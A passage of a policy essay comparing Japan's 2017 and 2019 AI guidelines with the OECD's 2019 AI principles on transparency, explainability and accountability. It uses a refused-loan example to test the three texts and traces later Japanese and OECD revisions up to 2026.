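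Under the annex, companies should also plan in advance how to respond to harm. Suggested steps include stopping the system or restoring an earlier version, reporting to those concerned, and paying compensation, which insurance can make easier. After serious harm, a third-party body might investigate the cause and make recommendations. The Conference did not say who should set up this body, or that the manufacturer should give it the logs. Police and courts can obtain evidence under their own powers, but investigators relying on the guidelines alone would see only the log data the manufacturer chose to disclose.

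## How the Japanese wording compares with the OECD principle

On 22 May 2019, eleven weeks before the Conference published the Utilization Guidelines, the OECD's 36 member countries and six partner countries adopted AI principles. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out these principles for "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that play an active role in an AI system's life cycle, from design to operation. Principle 1.3 covers transparency and explainability, and 1.5 covers accountability.

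### Principle 1.3, item by item

Under principle 1.3, AI actors should "commit to transparency and responsible disclosure" and provide meaningful information for four purposes:

- to give people a general understanding of AI systems, which a bank could do with a web page on how credit scoring works;
- to make stakeholders aware that they are dealing with an AI system, including at work;
- to enable those affected by a system to understand the outcome, whether it went for or against them;
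- to enable those whom the outcome harms to challenge it, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it.

The OECD's item on challenges is the most demanding. In a loan decision, the factors include income and debt, and the logic is how the model combined them. An applicant who knows both can argue that a figure is wrong or that the bank should not have counted it. But the OECD did not say who should hear the challenge, how quickly, or whether the bank must reconsider.

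All four items are subject to the same qualifier, that the information should be "appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art". A shop that forecasts umbrella sales needs to do very little, given the context. Under the state-of-the-art condition, a bank does not have to give an explanation that nobody yet knows how to produce, but expectations rise as methods improve. The qualifier does not mention cost, but a company could argue that cost is part of the context.

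Principle 1.5 is a single sentence stating that AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the other principles, depending on their roles, the context and the state of the art. The OECD did not define accountability there or mention reasons or compensation.

The OECD puts record-keeping under principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety. AI actors should "ensure traceability" of datasets, processes and decisions, so that people can analyse a system's outcomes and respond to inquiries. The Conference put logs under its transparency principle, and telling people about the use of AI under its accountability principle. A fair comparison therefore has to include principles whose titles don't match.

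### Five points of comparison

| | R&D Guidelines, 2017 | Utilization Guidelines, 2019 | OECD, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Developers | Providers and business users for transparency; all users for accountability | All AI actors |
| Verb | Pay attention; make efforts | The same in the principles; mostly "expected" in the commentary | Commit; provide; ensure (for traceability) |
| What to disclose | Reasons for results; warnings that the system may change | Reasons for results; a usage policy | The use of AI; how AI works in general; the factors and logic behind an outcome |
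| Who receives it | Users and other stakeholders | Users, consumers and affected third parties | Stakeholders, including everyone affected |
| What an affected person can do | Hope for an explanation | Ask questions, get an explanation and, where necessary, compensation | Understand the outcome and challenge it |

Together, the two Japanese texts address nearly the same people as the OECD, but the definitions of AI differ more. The Conference required software to change through learning, and the Utilization Guidelines cover only systems that can connect to a network, according to the draft of the Conference's 2019 report, *報告書 2019（案）* (2019). In 2019 the OECD included any machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The software that allocates nursery places may fall outside the Japanese definition but easily fits the OECD's.

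The OECD's "commit to" is hardly firmer than the Japanese "pay attention to", since a company can commit itself to transparency in a press release. But the OECD also asked AI actors to provide information, and an outsider can check whether an applicant received any. For traceability, the OECD used "ensure", the verb that the Conference dropped from its transparency principle in 2017. The OECD text is still not binding. It carries no penalty for companies, and the OECD committee that reports on how it is working does not inspect banks.

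The Japanese guidelines are much more useful to an engineer building a system, because they advise on logs, methods of explanation and usage policies. The OECD left such detail for later. In July 2019 its digital policy committee agreed to prepare practical guidance by the end of the year and heard about the draft Utilization Guidelines at the same meeting, according to the Conference's draft report.

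The Japanese and OECD texts differ most on the purpose of an explanation. In its commentary, the Conference wanted explanations to convince and reassure users, while the OECD wanted them to help people contest a result. For example, a bank that tells applicants its AI "considers your circumstances as a whole" may reassure some of them but gives them nothing to dispute. However, only the Japanese definition of accountability includes compensation.

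### A refused loan under the three texts

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a ¥2 million car loan. The bank uses scoring software from an outside developer and automatically refuses anyone who scores below 600. She scores 540. She would have passed if her credit record did not still show a ¥300,000 card debt that she repaid in March.

Under the R&D Guidelines, the developer should have paid attention to whether the bank could check the software's inputs and outputs and explain its results. If the developer did this well, the software can store the ¥300,000 figure with the score and show that debt lowered the score. The applicant benefits only if the bank uses these functions. The developer should also make efforts to be accountable to stakeholders, who arguably include the applicant. However, it has no dealings with her and could reasonably tell her to ask the bank.

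The loan applicant can expect more from the bank under the Utilization Guidelines. When she applies, the bank should tell her that AI will score her, since the decision may seriously affect her interests and no human makes it. It should keep a log of the data and the score, be able to explain the refusal, and give her a contact point for questions. She might also ask the bank to compensate her for her losses. If she had to borrow elsewhere at a rate three percentage points higher, the extra interest would be up to ¥60,000 in the first year.

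However, neither the transparency principle nor the accountability principle mentions the obvious remedy of correcting the debt and scoring her again. A helpful bank would do this once she pointed out the mistake, but a less helpful one could give her a general explanation, call the details a trade secret, and leave the refusal in place.

The OECD principle suits her problem better. The developer and the bank are both AI actors, and each has responsibilities that depend on its role. The bank should tell her that it used software and explain the factors and logic behind its decision in plain language, so that she can see the debt, produce her receipt and challenge the refusal. Traceability should let the bank trace the wrong figure to her credit record. Principle 1.3 does not mention trade secrets, although the bank could argue that "responsible" disclosure excludes them.

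But the OECD gave no advice on how long to keep records or how precise they should be, so the bank's records may not be enough to settle the matter. If the bank rejects her challenge, she has no appeal under principle 1.3. She would do best with a bank that followed both texts, because it would have the detailed log that the Conference recommended and let her use it to contest the decision.

### How far Japan influenced the OECD

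The Conference wrote in its draft report that Japanese experts had made a great contribution (大きな貢献) to the first draft of the OECD Recommendation by presenting Japan's various principles to the expert group, and that for this reason (このため) the Recommendation was consistent with Japan's own work. It thus claimed that Japanese experts took part, that they shaped the text, and that the Recommendation was consistent with Japan's work. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

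There is good evidence that Japan took part and helped set the agenda. This includes Japan's G7 proposal of 2016 and the Paris conference of 2017, which the OECD counts among the steps towards the Recommendation. Osamu Sudo, the Conference's chair, and Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, who chaired its study group on AI governance, both sat on the expert group. On 1 February 2019, eight days before the expert group finished its draft, members of Hirano's study group discussed the draft in Tokyo with representatives of the OECD secretariat.

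Nearly all of this comes from the Japanese side. Intellectual Property Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (2018) gives part of the same account, but the journalist was reporting a speech by Masahiko Tominaga, an MIC vice-minister. The OECD traces its work on AI to a forum it held in 2016 and credits no single country with the principles. Sudo and Hirano were two of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. After the experts had finished, the OECD's digital policy committee developed the text further in consultation with other OECD bodies.

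Evidence of influence on the wording is much weaker. Principle 1.3 does not include the most distinctive idea in the Japanese drafts, the verifiability of inputs and outputs, which one would expect to find there if the drafts had shaped it. The nearest equivalent, traceability, comes under a different principle and is broader. The Japanese principles contain neither the OECD's item on awareness nor its item on challenges. The shared headings of transparency and accountability are weak evidence, because the engineers' association IEEE and the European Commission's expert group also used both in the spring of 2019. The OECD's phrase "human-centric" resembles the title of Japan's Social Principles, but G7 ministers had already written about "Human Centric AI" in Turin in 2017.

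Japanese experts may still have changed the text in ways that cannot be seen by comparing the published versions, for instance by arguing against a stricter draft. The Conference gave no example of a phrase that Japanese experts proposed and the OECD adopted. The expert group's minutes and successive drafts would be better evidence than either side's summary.

The claim of consistency is true in the limited sense that a company could follow all three texts without contradiction. But the texts are not equivalent, as the loan example shows, and consistency would not prove influence. The Conference had the OECD's final wording for eleven weeks before it published the Utilization Guidelines, but it did not amend either principle to include the possibility of a challenge.

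Japan had a clearer effect on who accepted the OECD principles. It chaired the G20 in 2019, and in June the G20 ministers agreed to non-binding AI principles taken from the OECD Recommendation. This extended the principles to large countries outside the OECD, such as China and India.

### The OECD's revision of 2024

The OECD revised principle 1.3 on 3 May 2024 to clarify what information AI actors should provide, according to the current edition of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The item on general understanding of AI systems now mentions their capabilities and limitations. In 2019, the OECD had linked plain information about factors and logic to challenging a result. The revision moved it to the item on understanding a result and added information about the sources of the data.

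Everyone affected should therefore receive this information, including applicants who got their loans, but only "where feasible and useful". The OECD also wrote "processes and/or logic", so a bank might describe its procedure without explaining how the model weighed the woman's repaid debt. The item on challenges now asks for information that enables people to challenge the output. She can still argue that she needs to know the factors to do so, but the OECD's 2019 text mentioned them explicitly.

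The OECD also moved traceability from its safety principle to its accountability principle. Under the revised principle 1.5, AI actors should manage risks throughout a system's life, including by cooperating with suppliers and users (OECD, 2024). The principle still does not mention compensation.

### Which Japanese limits survived to 2026

MIC and the economy ministry have revised the AI Guidelines for Business several times since the guidelines replaced the Conference's texts in April 2024. The Tokyo law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) lists updates in November 2024 and March 2025. The latest version is the ministries' *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), dated 31 March. The Diet also passed an AI Act in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), which the government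 adopted on 19 December, is based on Article 13 of that law.

The ministries have since loosened several of the 2019 limits. The 2019 transparency principle covered the verifiability of "inputs/outputs", but the ministries now want logs of training, of inference (the process by which a model produces a result) and of the rationales for decisions, as far as the amount and content of the data allow. This restores part of what the drafters removed in 2017. The ministries also write of "ensuring" verifiability again, although the sentence begins with the milder "it is important that".

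People whom companies evaluate with AI have gained the most. In 2019, a bank did not necessarily need a usage policy if a human really made the decision. Under the 2026 version, a company that uses AI to evaluate someone, even only as a reference, should tell that person and give an explanation if asked. A human should make a reasonable judgment, allowing for the tendency to trust machines too much. The bank in the loan example would therefore have to stop refusing people automatically, which goes further than OECD principle 1.3.

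The ministries' wording on challenges is still weaker than the OECD's. Under accountability, they suggest that companies give stakeholders opportunities, "as necessary", to comment on incorrect output. In a footnote, they call it desirable to take appropriate measures when someone disadvantaged by an AI evaluation inquires or asks for information. This would help the applicant report the repaid debt, but the bank would decide which measures are appropriate.

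Trade secrets offer companies less protection than before. The two ministries kept the 2019 position that transparency does not necessarily mean disclosing algorithms or source code, and they still want companies to respect trade secrets. But they added that companies must still meet the requests on explainability and accountability. A bank that follows the guidelines could keep its code secret, but could hardly use that secrecy as a reason to give the applicant no explanation.

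The ministries' note on non-disclosure no longer mentions training data, which the Conference had listed beside algorithms and source code. In the December 2025 guideline, the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters went further and called it desirable for companies to respond as far as possible to requests to disclose training data. Under the guideline, a company should first consider the request sincerely and discuss it, even if the data is a trade secret.

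The government then made a more specific request of generative AI companies in a code on intellectual property, adopted on 25 August 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* reports that companies accepting the code will notify the government and describe on their websites how they train their models, what types of data they use and how they collect it. Under certain conditions, they will also answer users and rights holders who ask whether the data includes material that could lead to copyright infringement. The code covers foreign companies that offer AI services in Japan, but a company may accept only part of it. The code is more useful to novelists than to loan applicants, because credit-scoring models are not normally generative AI.

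The main limits remain. All these texts are still voluntary, even the guideline based on the AI Act. Under that guideline, companies should disclose information and make later checks possible only "within the limits of what is necessary and technically feasible". Accountability applies within limits that are reasonable from technical, institutional and societal perspectives. This gives a company at least as many grounds for doing less as the technical and economic limits that the Conference's secretariat proposed in 2016.

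The successor to the Conference's guidelines is narrower in two respects. The ministries no longer address consumers or data providers, so the owner of a smart speaker does not have to account for it to visitors. They also redefined accountability as taking factual and legal responsibility for AI and setting the conditions for doing so. Legal responsibility can include paying damages, but the definition no longer mentions compensation, the only remedy that the Conference offered in 2019 and the OECD did not.
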